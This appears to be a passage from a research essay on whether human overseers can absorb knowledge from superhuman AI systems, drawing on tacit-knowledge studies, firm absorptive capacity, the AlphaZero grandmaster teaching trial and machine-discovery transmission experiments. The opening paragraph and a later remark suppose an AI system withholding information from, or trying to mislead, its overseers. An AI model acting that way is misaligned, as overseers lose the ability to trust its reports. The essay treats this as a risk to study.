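Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that the source withholds or that a journal has no space to print. An AI system can write as much as anyone is willing to read, which removes the limit on space but doesn't prevent withholding. One of the laser scientists admitted to telling visitors nothing but the truth, "but not the whole truth", and others answered questions without volunteering anything. An AI system could do the same to an overseer who doesn't know what to ask. Visitors to a laboratory can at least look at the apparatus. The equivalent for an overseer is access to the AI system's logs and internal workings, not only to its own account of them.

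Mismatched salience means that the two sides pay attention to different things. An experiment has countless variables, so the source doesn't realise what the recipient needs to hear, and the recipient doesn't know what to ask. The length of the thread is an example. A longer text may make this worse by burying the one sentence the reader needs. In the laboratory, the two sides solved the problem by watching each other work. An AI system could be good at watching an overseer work. If it can see every step the overseer takes through a case, it can point to the step where the overseer went wrong.

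Ostensive knowledge is what people can convey only by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel it, such as the right amount of grease on a thread. More text helps little, but an AI system can provide plenty of demonstrations. A chess program could show fifty positions where a plan works beside fifty similar ones where it fails. But the recipient must be able to perceive the difference. Anyone can see a band of grease, whereas a player might study all hundred positions without seeing what separates them.

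Knowledge is unrecognised when the source does something important without realising that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Stradivarius's varnish. Stradivarius passed it on to his apprentices, but people had only just recognised its importance when Collins wrote. Asking for a longer explanation doesn't help if the source doesn't know what to include, and it is unclear how well AI models can report their own methods. Imitation is also harder with AI, since a person can copy how a colleague tightens a clamp but not how a neural network combines millions of numbers. Unlike the visitors to Moscow, however, researchers can change parts of a network one at a time and see what spoils the result. That could reveal which parts matter, though someone would still have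 to work out what those parts do.

The last kind, uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, includes the ability to speak one's native language in well-formed phrases without knowing how. People acquire it by spending time with others who have it and unconsciously copying them. People disagree about whether science will ever make this knowledge explicit, and Collins leaves the question open.

An overseer has no obvious way to acquire this kind of knowledge from a machine. Language models learn much of human usage from text, but no person grows up in a community of systems like AlphaZero. The sapphire study doesn't show a way either. Collins found that no such knowledge passed between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because they already shared the language of science. He expects such differences to show only when very different scientific outlooks meet, and the outlooks of a superhuman system and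 its overseer may well differ that much.

### Tacit, or only costly to write down?

Some economists think that the word "tacit" makes ordinary costs sound mysterious. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) take this sceptical view in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. As Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they distinguish three kinds of knowledge: what people have already articulated, what they could articulate but haven't, and what nobody can articulate. They set aside the third kind as "not very interesting" and argue that whether people write down the rest depends on the costs and benefits.

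They also argue that many studies of tacit knowledge wrongly describe written knowledge as unwritten. Members of a research group may know their manual, or "codebook", so well that nobody opens it. A visitor who never sees it in use concludes that it doesn't exist. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, adds that the group's jargon can strengthen this impression.

Collins's cases partly support the economists. Some of the knowledge in them fits in a short sentence, such as "keep the capacitor close to the electrode" or "use silk, not piano wire". Even the amount of grease might be given as a weight, if readers had a sensitive enough balance. New tools can also let people express things they once could not. Polanyi's example was that people can recognise a face without being able to say how. Bartholomaei points out that police can now help a witness reconstruct a face by choosing from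 pictures of noses, mouths and other features.

However, the sentence about the capacitor is easy to write only for someone who already knows that the distance matters. Somebody first had to find out why some lasers worked and others didn't. Writing knowledge down therefore includes discovering what it is, which can take most of the effort.

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) also object, in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, that the economists fail to separate knowing facts from having skills, that putting knowledge into writing usually loses something, and that doing so isn't always progress. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early efforts to manage knowledge concentrated on how the company thought people should do the work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. A tidy written account of how an AI system reaches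 its decisions could do similar damage if people stopped looking at what the system does.

A codebook is also useful only to readers who can understand it. If they need a second codebook to do so, the second may require a third. Cowan and colleagues themselves accept that what is codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third.

An AI system can write thousands of pages at very little cost, which should remove much of the reason for leaving things unwritten, but reading each page would take people as much effort as before. An idea that no human has also requires work before it can be written down. Kimble notes that where no codebook exists, someone must first develop a conceptual framework and a language for it. Hewitt and colleagues' proposal to coin new words for machine concepts would be a start on this, but every overseer would then have to learn the words.

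Collins and the economists disagree less than they first appear to. Collins's definition of tacit knowledge includes things that people merely haven't written down. According to *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013), his later work describes secrets and similar cases as tacit only in relation to particular circumstances, and as less interesting in theory than knowledge that may be impossible to state. The economists' argument works well for concealed knowledge and mismatched salience, but less well for unrecognised knowledge, which someone has to discover first. They don't try to apply it to uncognisable knowledge.

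### The case for apprenticeship

Apprenticeship deals with several of these problems at once. The learner works beside an expert and sees what the expert does, including things the expert would never think to mention, and the expert sees the learner's mistakes. In the laser study, every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. In four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped, people moved between laboratories for an extended time.

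For overseers, this suggests working through many cases with an AI system, with correction, before relying on its explanations for an important decision. It also suggests caution about intermediaries. A manager who gets a summary of the system's reasoning from an analyst who couldn't apply it is in much the same position as the people who tried to learn to build a laser from someone who had all the details but didn't have a laser.

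An AI teacher would at least be easier to reach than a human one. One of the TEA laser's inventors calculated that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and demands to appear at conferences and lectures stopped his development work for a year. An AI system can teach thousands of people at once while continuing its other work.

Not everyone has to serve an apprenticeship forever. Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine:

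- scientists meet, and details that one side had overlooked become obvious;
- research explains why a habit matters, so that people can write it down;
- a skill that nobody can put into words spreads from person to person until much of the field has it;
- someone packages the procedure so that users no longer need the skill.

Packaging differs from the others because it spreads the result without the understanding. Two Canadian firms were making TEA lasers by the time of the 1974 study, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build its own. A laboratory can use a laser it has bought without learning why its own didn't work. A proof assistant packages verification in much the same way, so mathematicians can rely on a theorem without understanding why it holds.

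The evidence for apprenticeship is fairly thin. It comes from about a dozen laboratories in the laser study and mainly two groups in the sapphire study. Nobody assigned laboratories at random to make visits, so those that did may have been better connected or more determined. Collins says that a new, hands-on field like laser building was unusually suitable for his argument. He mentions surveys in which theoretical scientists reported getting little information outside formal channels, though he suspects that they don't notice what they pick up from colleagues. Collins and other researchers have also found tacit knowledge in biological procedures, veterinary surgery and nuclear weapons design, but most of this work is still manual, unlike approving a loan or following a chess plan.

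The physicists also had far more in common with each other than an overseer has with an AI system. Checkhov and his hosts had the same kind of hands and eyes, and similar training. They knew what a resonance was, and when one of them saw that something mattered, the others could usually see it too. The Glasgow group still needed a year and several visits. An overseer should expect more to go wrong, although endless examples and instant correction from the AI might make up for some of it.

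Apprentices also need to know when they have got something right. In 1972 Collins drove around North America visiting laboratories, planning to compare the TEA laser with gravitational-wave detectors. He told Physics Today that he realised near the end of the trip that the comparison wouldn't work. It was obvious when a laser worked, but physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything at all. They needed to know the right result to tell whether a detector worked, but they needed a working detector to find the right result. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress.

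Where people can't check a superhuman system's answers independently, someone learning from it has the same problem and can't tell whether they are learning its skill or its mistakes. In chess, the result of the game provides that check. If the system is advising a government on a 30-year energy plan, the result may come decades too late.

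## Studies of firms: prior knowledge and the cost of technology transfer

Collins described in detail how knowledge moved, or failed to move, between about a dozen laboratories. Economists and management researchers have studied the same problem in hundreds of companies, some of which had much less in common than two groups of physicists. They inferred learning from research budgets, patents and questionnaires rather than observing it directly.

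### Why knowledge builds on knowledge

According to Cohen and Levinthal, prior knowledge helps people learn because they store new information in memory by linking it to concepts they already have. Brief exposure to the background isn't enough, though. The psychologist Harry Harlow concluded that learners who stop practising one kind of problem before they have reliably mastered it carry little over to the next kind.

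Cohen and Levinthal also cite a 1985 study by Pirolli and Anderson of students learning to program. Almost all the students wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. An overseer who has seen hundreds of an AI system's correct answers but doesn't know why they were correct may be no better prepared for a new case than the weaker students were for a new program.

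Both breadth and depth of prior knowledge help. If nobody knows which field the next useful idea will come from, a varied background makes it more likely that part of the idea will be familiar. In Truong and colleagues' model, this amounts to giving the explainer more starting points.

A firm's absorptive capacity also depends on how its employees communicate. When outside knowledge is hard for most of the staff to follow, firms often rely on a "gatekeeper", who keeps up with developments elsewhere and translates them for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a gifted gatekeeper isn't enough, because the colleagues still need some background to follow the translation. Similarly, if an oversight board relied on one expert to interpret an AI system, its members would understand only as much of the expert's explanation as their own background allowed.

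A firm cannot quickly buy the absorptive capacity it lacks. Newly hired specialists know their field but not the firm's products, procedures and problems, so they take considerable time to become useful. Cohen and Levinthal argue that some people need to have both kinds of knowledge.

### How a firm can fail to see what it is missing

If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, a firm that stops learning about a fast-moving field will find it more expensive to catch up, because it lacks the background for each new development. It also becomes worse at judging whether catching up is worthwhile. Cohen and Levinthal call the result "lockout".

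For example, a maker of electromechanical calculators might decide that electronics isn't worth researching. A few years later, a new component makes electronic calculators practical. Engineers who had worked on electronics would see why the component matters, but this firm has none, so it keeps its low opinion of electronics and still invests nothing. By the time rivals' sales make the mistake obvious, the firm is years behind. Some firms did leave the calculator industry when it switched to electronics, but that alone doesn't show that they left for this reason.

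Every decision in this story could be reasonable given what the firm knew at the time. Cohen and Levinthal suggest the same is true of some cases of "not invented here" syndrome, in which firms reject outside ideas. The people rejecting an idea may know too little to see its value, rather than being proud or lazy.

An organisation that oversees AI could be locked out in the same way. Suppose a regulator stops employing people who study how AI systems work, because the systems are performing well and the staff are expensive. When a new system starts to reason in a way that should worry the regulator, nobody there recognises the problem, so nobody asks for the budget to rebuild the team. The regulator's confidence in its oversight would then be poor evidence that the oversight was adequate.

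### Inferring absorptive capacity from research budgets

Cohen and Levinthal couldn't observe absorptive capacity directly, so they looked for its effect on research and development (R&D) spending. They assumed that a firm's R&D both produces new knowledge and enables the firm to use knowledge produced elsewhere. The second function matters more when the outside knowledge is hard to absorb. They therefore expected that firms would spend more on their own R&D when more useful outside knowledge was available, especially if that knowledge was hard to absorb.

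They treated basic science as harder to absorb than applied science because basic researchers rarely aim their work at a particular firm's needs. Their data covered R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 by 1,719 business units of 318 American firms. In a separate survey, managers of R&D laboratories had rated the relevance of 11 sciences to their industry on a seven-point scale.

The prediction held. In one of the main estimates, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with R&D spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08% of sales. They classed computer science as applied, but its result looked more like that of a basic science, which they suggest was because the field was advancing so fast. R&D spending also varied with the source of the knowledge. It had the strongest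 link with the importance of universities, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment. They had predicted this order, which runs from the least tailored knowledge to the most, but not every step was statistically significant.

They also tested whether firms do more research when more knowledge leaks between them. Leaks give a firm a reason to do more if it needs its own research to learn from its rivals, although economists had usually assumed that firms do less when rivals can easily learn from their work. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industries that Cohen and Levinthal could examine separately, R&D spending was higher where more knowledge leaked, but this result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their methods.

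This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured what the employees knew or learned. The spending pattern fits the idea that firms do research partly to understand other people's research, but it could also arise because basic science offers more opportunities worth pursuing. Three years of spending data can't test lockout, which would take much longer to develop, so lockout remains a plausible argument supported by examples.

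### What it costs to move a technology

A firm can copy a technical drawing for almost nothing, but getting another factory to make the product takes engineers' time, training and failed attempts. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, Teece (1977) measured the difficulty of moving a manufacturing technology between countries by the value of all the resources needed for the transfer to succeed. The equivalent for an AI explanation would include all the resources people use to understand it.

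Transferring technology faster costs more. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (Teece, 1977) estimated how much more each of 20 international projects, which set up factories abroad using American technology, would cost if the firm completed it sooner. An elasticity of 2, for instance, means that finishing 10% sooner costs roughly 20% more. The estimates were higher for technologies that no firm had yet commercialised. If explanations follow the same pattern, overseers will find it hardest to speed up their understanding of an AI system's most original ideas.

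*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied transfers within companies, where patents and trade secrets shouldn't get in the way. Companies often find that one unit performs twice as well as a comparable one, yet the weaker unit doesn't adopt the stronger unit's methods. Managers tend to blame motives, such as jealousy between divisions, poor incentives and resistance to change.

Szulanski doubted that cost was a good measure of a transfer's difficulty, because one would also need to know what the same transfer would have cost had it gone smoothly. He instead asked the people involved what had gone wrong and how much they had needed to improvise. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire each to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party. He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente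 and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to methods of accounting for costs.

He then used a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of barriers most closely associated with a weighted mix of difficulties. Barriers with larger weights contribute more to the association. The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, at 0.53, followed by causal ambiguity (0.34) and an arduous relationship between the two units (0.33). The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18, and the source's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.05.

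Causal ambiguity means that people can't determine exactly why a practice works. The laser scientist with four contradictory theories of his own machine had this problem, and anyone trying to explain a neural network's decisions may have it too. In an arduous relationship, the two sides are distant or find it hard to communicate. Laboratory visits helped physicists overcome that barrier.

The findings suggest that transfer can fail even when the source is well-intentioned and the recipient is willing. If so, making an AI system honest would solve only part of the problem. But Szulanski deliberately chose companies with strong incentives to transfer good practices, so motivation may have mattered little because most people in his sample were already motivated enough. His results therefore provide little evidence about an AI system that tries to mislead its overseers, or about reviewers whose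 employer rewards them for approving things quickly.

Because many answers were missing, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires. A second analysis with 142 ranked the same three barriers highest, but Szulanski accepts that the smaller weights are unreliable. The sample also included few transfers that firms had abandoned. The measure of absorptive capacity asked whether the recipient could identify, value and apply the new knowledge, and people who had just struggled through a transfer would naturally answer no. Some of the association between low absorptive capacity and difficult transfers may therefore arise because respondents described the same difficulty in both measures.

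### Capacity depends on the source

Cohen and Levinthal mostly treated absorptive capacity as something a firm has more or less of in a given field. Lane and Lubatkin (1998) argued that it also depends on whom the firm is learning from. They studied alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies and found that alliances worked better when the partners had similar knowledge and were similar as organisations. For example, the pharmaceutical company learned more when the two companies' employees published in more of the same journals.

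A pharmaceutical company with a large research budget might learn a lot from one biotechnology firm and very little from another. Likewise, an overseer who understands one AI system's explanations may not understand those of its successor, even if the overseer has forgotten nothing. If the new system relies on different concepts, the overseer is less able to absorb its explanations, and passing a test on the old system doesn't show that the overseer can understand the new one.

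The size of this effect is uncertain. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, tracked how often allied firms' patents cited each other and found that technological similarity increased learning only modestly. Learning also rose and then fell over the course of an alliance, so a single measurement could be misleading about how well two partners were suited.

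### The best distance for learning

A simple version of the inverted-U model that Nooteboom and colleagues proposed for alliances assumes that partners with identical knowledge understand each other perfectly and have nothing new to say. Let d be the cognitive distance between them. The novelty of what the recipient hears is a·d, and the share the recipient understands is 1 − b·d. Learning is the product:

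L = a·d(1 − b·d) = a·d − ab·d²

The slope of this curve, a − 2ab·d, is zero at d = 1/(2b), where learning reaches its maximum of a/(4b). When b is smaller, understanding falls off more slowly with distance, as it might for a recipient with more relevant training.

As an illustration, let a = 10 and b = 1. Learning peaks at 2.5 when the distance is 0.5. It falls to 0.9 at a distance of 0.9 and to zero at a distance of 1, where the recipient understands nothing. Halving b moves the peak to a distance of 1 and doubles its height to 5. These numbers are invented, as are all the numbers in the table.

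| Distance | Share understood, b = 1 | Learning, b = 1 | Share understood, b = 0.5 | Learning, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.9 | 55% | 4.95 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 5 |

Halving b makes almost no difference at a distance of 0.1, but at 0.9 it increases learning more than fivefold. If the model is roughly right, preparation matters most when the source is far away. In the model, if the source is moving away, b has to halve each time the distance doubles for the recipient to keep understanding the same share.

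Nooteboom and colleagues tested the inverted U by following 116 large companies in chemicals, car making and pharmaceuticals, which formed 994 technology alliances with one another between 1986 and 1996. They measured cognitive distance on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing the technical fields in which each company's patents were concentrated. They measured innovation by counting later patents, and classified a patent as exploratory if the company had filed none in that class during the previous five years.

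The number of exploratory patents followed an inverted U, peaking at a distance of 38.1. Patents in familiar classes did not follow this pattern, and in the basic version of the analysis, companies filed fewer of them as distance increased. This makes sense if partners who are refining an existing technology need to understand each other and gain little from unfamiliar ideas.

The data cover only part of the curve, and none of the companies came near the point where learning stops. The largest distance in the sample was 52.5, and the researchers estimate that a company at that distance would file only about a fifth fewer exploratory patents than one at the peak. The data also can't show why the curve bends, because the researchers counted patents but didn't measure how much anyone understood. They couldn't link patents to particular alliances, so they used each company's average distance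 from its partners. A company with one very close partner and one very distant one would look the same as a company with two in between.

### Whether past research helps

Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that firms that have done more research should cope better with distant partners. Nooteboom and colleagues tested this by counting the patents each firm had obtained in the previous five years. Firms with more past patents did produce more new ones, but this advantage shrank as distance grew, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For exploratory patents, the advantage would have disappeared just beyond the largest distance in the sample.

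The researchers considered three explanations. Companies with a lot of established knowledge might find radically different ideas harder to absorb. They might find something useful in any partner, even a close one, so that distance mattered less. Or they might already know much of what a partner could tell them, and so need more distant partners to learn anything new. The researchers called the last explanation the "boredom hypothesis", and a further test favoured it.

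However, boredom alone couldn't explain why companies with more past patents did better overall. Past research must also have improved their ability to absorb knowledge, made even close partners more useful to them, or both, but the researchers couldn't tell which from the data. In the 2007 version, they write that past R&D "appears to increase absorptive capacity". Their 2005 conference paper described the need for greater distance as a new hypothesis suggested by the results, so it needs testing on other data.

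This weakens the most hopeful reading of the model, in which training halves b and makes it possible to learn from distant sources. The alliance data are compatible with that reading but don't establish it. But boredom is unlikely to be a problem for someone overseeing a superhuman system, because the system will produce plenty that is new to them.

### From firms to overseers

The largest difficulty in applying these studies to oversight is that a firm can benefit from a partial understanding that could be unsafe for an overseer. In the simple model, a recipient at the best distance for learning understands exactly half of what the source conveys, whatever the value of b. That may be enough for a firm, which can ignore the rest of an idea if half of it leads to a profitable product. But an overseer who approves a medical treatment after understanding half of the explanation may have missed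 a danger described in the rest.

The table shows the same problem. With b = 1, the recipient learns 0.9 at distances of both 0.1 and 0.9, but understands 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. Both recipients would get the same innovation score, but an overseer needs the first recipient's level of understanding. For oversight, the share understood matters more than its product with novelty. In the model, that share only falls as distance grows, so the optimal distance for an overseer is zero.

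Firms can also tolerate failures that overseers can't. A company can learn nothing from nine alliances and still profit from a tenth, but when an overseer misunderstands nine decisions, a good result on the tenth doesn't make those nine harmless.

The measurements are another weak point. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006) reviewed the research on absorptive capacity and concluded that the idea had become reified, meaning that researchers took it for granted and no longer stated its assumptions, which undermined the validity of their studies. R&D spending, patents and shared journals are all plausible signs that a firm can absorb knowledge, but they are different things and none tests comprehension; a firm may patent heavily, for example, because it has good lawyers.

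These studies measure distances only between human organisations. A car maker and a pharmaceutical company hold very different patents, but both employ people who learned the same school mathematics, and they could hire each other's engineers. The scale runs from identical patent portfolios to very different ones and doesn't include concepts that no human has. Extending the curve to a superhuman system would be guesswork. The studies do give reason for concern, since people had trouble transferring knowledge even between units of the same company.

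The link between research and absorptive capacity may be changing. Cohen and Levinthal could use R&D spending as a proxy for absorptive capacity because the people who did the R&D learned from it. AI companies are now handing much of this work to AI systems, as Chan and colleagues describe. Such a company could increase its research budget and its patents every year while its staff understood less of the research, even if they lost no skills by relying on AI. Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms do basic research partly to be able to follow discoveries made elsewhere. For the same reason, an AI company that wants its reviewers to follow its systems' work may have to pay some of them to do research that the systems already do better.

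## Experiments in teaching people what a machine has discovered

Patents and research budgets provide only indirect evidence of what people have learned from one another. Experiments can test learning directly. Researchers show people a better method that a machine has found, then have them try new problems on their own. In the most ambitious experiment of this kind, researchers tried to teach four of the world's best chess players what AlphaZero had discovered.

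### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that explores where those moves lead. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each position, and the list has 16,384 entries in the two layers where Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights, one per entry, and that the weighted sum of the entries is high when the concept is present. Researchers have found many familiar concepts in neural networks this way, but the method misses any concept that a network stores in a more complicated form.

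To find concepts that nobody had named, they relied on AlphaZero's own choices. In each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers and rejects. Let z⁺ be the network's numbers at one step of the preferred line, z⁻ the numbers at the same step of a rejected line, and v the weights. The researchers looked for the v with the smallest total weight for which, at every step:

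v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Keeping the total small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers. Suppose a layer had three numbers, (4, 7, 2) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 2) in the rejected one. Only the second number differs, so the weights (0, 1, 0) separate the two lines, giving them scores of 7 and 3. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

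The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, so AlphaZero had probably learned an idea behind the disagreement late in its training. The search still produced many sets of weights that were useless or matched familiar ideas, and two filters removed most of these.

The first filter tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

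The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected the patterns that appear in the network when it processes grandmasters' games and when it processes AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

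Neither filter involved a human learner. Testing whether one version of AlphaZero could learn a concept from another may have let through concepts that would baffle people and excluded some that people would find easy. A concept could also count as novel if grandmasters knew it but rarely played it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants held, or had held, world championship titles. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round. They didn't explain the concepts verbally or say which puzzles shared a concept.

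| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, gave the fourth player's final score as 44%. By either figure, that player barely improved. All four improved, but even they missed more than half of the new puzzles after the lesson.

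One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on a single concept to solving two of four. In one of the first four, the grandmaster had moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. The resulting position differs only in that Black's pawn has advanced, which weakens Black's king. In AlphaZero's predicted line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, or nine points for six by the usual count. After this sacrifice, White is better if the pawn is on h6 but losing otherwise.

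In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but that description fits many good moves. The player may have learned something from the examples that nobody involved could put into words, much as Checkhov's hosts learned how much grease to use by watching him. Alternatively, the player may just have found two of the new puzzles easier.

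After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players got better at finding its moves for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues mention possible influences on the scores, including differences in difficulty between puzzles, concepts that are hard to teach, and overthinking. A player who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions might, for instance, reject an obvious move that is right. An overseer trained only on an AI system's most surprising successes could make the same mistake.

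### How far to trust the result

Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. The 13 concepts produced a net gain of 11 puzzles, and with eight rises and two falls, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the average gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of about seven, so luck is a more plausible explanation than the reported figures imply. Some real improvement is still likely, but the trial measured it poorly. Each concept also went to only one player, so the results can't distinguish a hard concept from a player having a bad day.

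The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts, or only that the answers in this study tended to be strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming could explain part of the gain, though they think it less likely in top players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. When they taught the student network, they controlled for this by also training it on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The network also improved on random positions after studying a single concept, which suggests that lessons of this kind can improve play in general.

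The researchers counted a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it. This is usually a reasonable standard, because AlphaZero is stronger than any human player. But when several moves are equally good, it rewards players for matching AlphaZero rather than for playing well. In the preprint, a grandmaster disputes the supposedly correct move in a position that is drawn anyway. Using a different chess program to judge the quality of each player's move would have avoided this problem.

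The trial suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas after researchers have discarded almost everything that another AI couldn't learn easily. A teacher can choose to teach only the ideas that remain, but an overseer has to deal with whatever idea lies behind the decision at hand, which may be one of the 97.6% that were filtered out.

AlphaZero's ideas may also have been unusually close to human ones, and grandmasters bring decades of relevant knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its network represents many concepts that chess players already use, although it was not trained on human games. This closeness to human ideas may not extend to every part of a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They detected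 human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

A better lesson might have taught the grandmasters more. They had a fixed amount of time and couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing such questions in future. AI tutors can already hold that kind of conversation about familiar subjects. In *StudentBench* (2026), 2,383 people prepared for parts of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, and those with AI tutors improved as much on average as those with human tutors. One AI tutor matched an expert human at about a 918th of the cost per percentage point gained. But the GRE has an answer key and covers material that people already understand, so the tutors didn't have to convey an idea that no human had ever had. What people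 learn from working with AI is understudied, according to Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*.

### Passing a discovery down five generations

For a machine's idea to be useful to an institution, people must also be able to teach it to their successors. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people recruited online. Participants made ten moves through a network of linked positions. Each link changed their score by between −50 and +400 points, and they could see only the links from their current position.

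The obvious strategy was to avoid losses and move back and forth along links worth 200 points, which could earn up to 2,000. But a player who accepted three early losses of 50 could reach the links worth 400 and use them for the remaining seven moves, earning 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650 points. A small neural network found this strategy after about five minutes of training, although it too could see only the next set of links.

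The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Every player was human in half of the populations, while the other half began with three machines among the eight first-generation players and had only humans after that. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

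Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the players who could learn from a machine chose to do so. All 15 of these populations learned the strategy, and nine still had it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone.

Brinkmann and colleagues counted a generation as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so it could qualify even if the other seven players had not learned the strategy. In average score across all players, the mixed populations' lead over the human-only ones fell from about 405 points among the players who learned directly from machines to about 229 points three generations later.

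The players also wrote down their strategies. In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of the human players in each later generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost none had mentioned it before watching someone else play. Many people therefore learned an idea they could state. The rest may have followed the strategy without being able to describe it, failed to learn it, or not bothered to write it down. The players knew that nobody in the next generation would read their answers, so they had little reason to write good ones.

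The strategy is simple to state: accept the first three losses, then move between two high-scoring points. Every participant already understood the ideas involved. They lacked a reason to try something that looked foolish, and seeing the machine's scores gave them one. The experiment shows that people can learn and preserve a surprising use of familiar ideas, but it doesn't test whether they could do the same with an explanation that depends on a concept they lack.

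Brinkmann and colleagues had to search for a task of suitable difficulty. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help, while strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex to learn and pass on. These failed pilots may be as informative about oversight as the successful experiment. Like the filters in the chess study, this selection limits the main result to discoveries that were likely to be teachable.

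### When discoveries survive

To see how far the result might extend, Brinkmann and colleagues simulated populations with the same structure. Each simulated player used one of three strategies, which earned 600, 1,400 or 2,200 points on average. They varied how likely a human was to discover the best strategy, with machines 1,000 times as likely to discover it, and how likely a learner was to pick it up from someone else.

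Machines gave the populations a lasting advantage only when the strategy was hard for humans to discover, possible for the machines to discover, and not too hard to pass on. Humans didn't need the machines for strategies they could easily discover themselves, and strategies that were too hard to pass on disappeared after the machines were gone.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the ease of learning. Suppose only one of the eight players in a generation knows the strategy. A learner who sees five of the eight has a 5/8 chance of seeing that player and, if so, will choose the one with the best score. If a learner picks up the strategy from watching 70% of the time, the chance that none of the eight learners in the next generation gets it is:

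(1 − 5/8 × 0.7)⁸ ≈ 1%

If watching works only 10% of the time, the chance that everyone fails to learn rises to about 60%. An organisation could lower that chance by having more people try.

Learners must also be able to tell who is worth learning from. In the simulation, introducing machines made no lasting difference when players learned from a random member of the previous generation instead of the best performer. The network game displayed everyone's score, but many overseers have no comparable measure. If a hospital can't tell which of its doctors best understands a diagnostic system, new staff may learn from the most confident one.

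### Better wheels without better explanations

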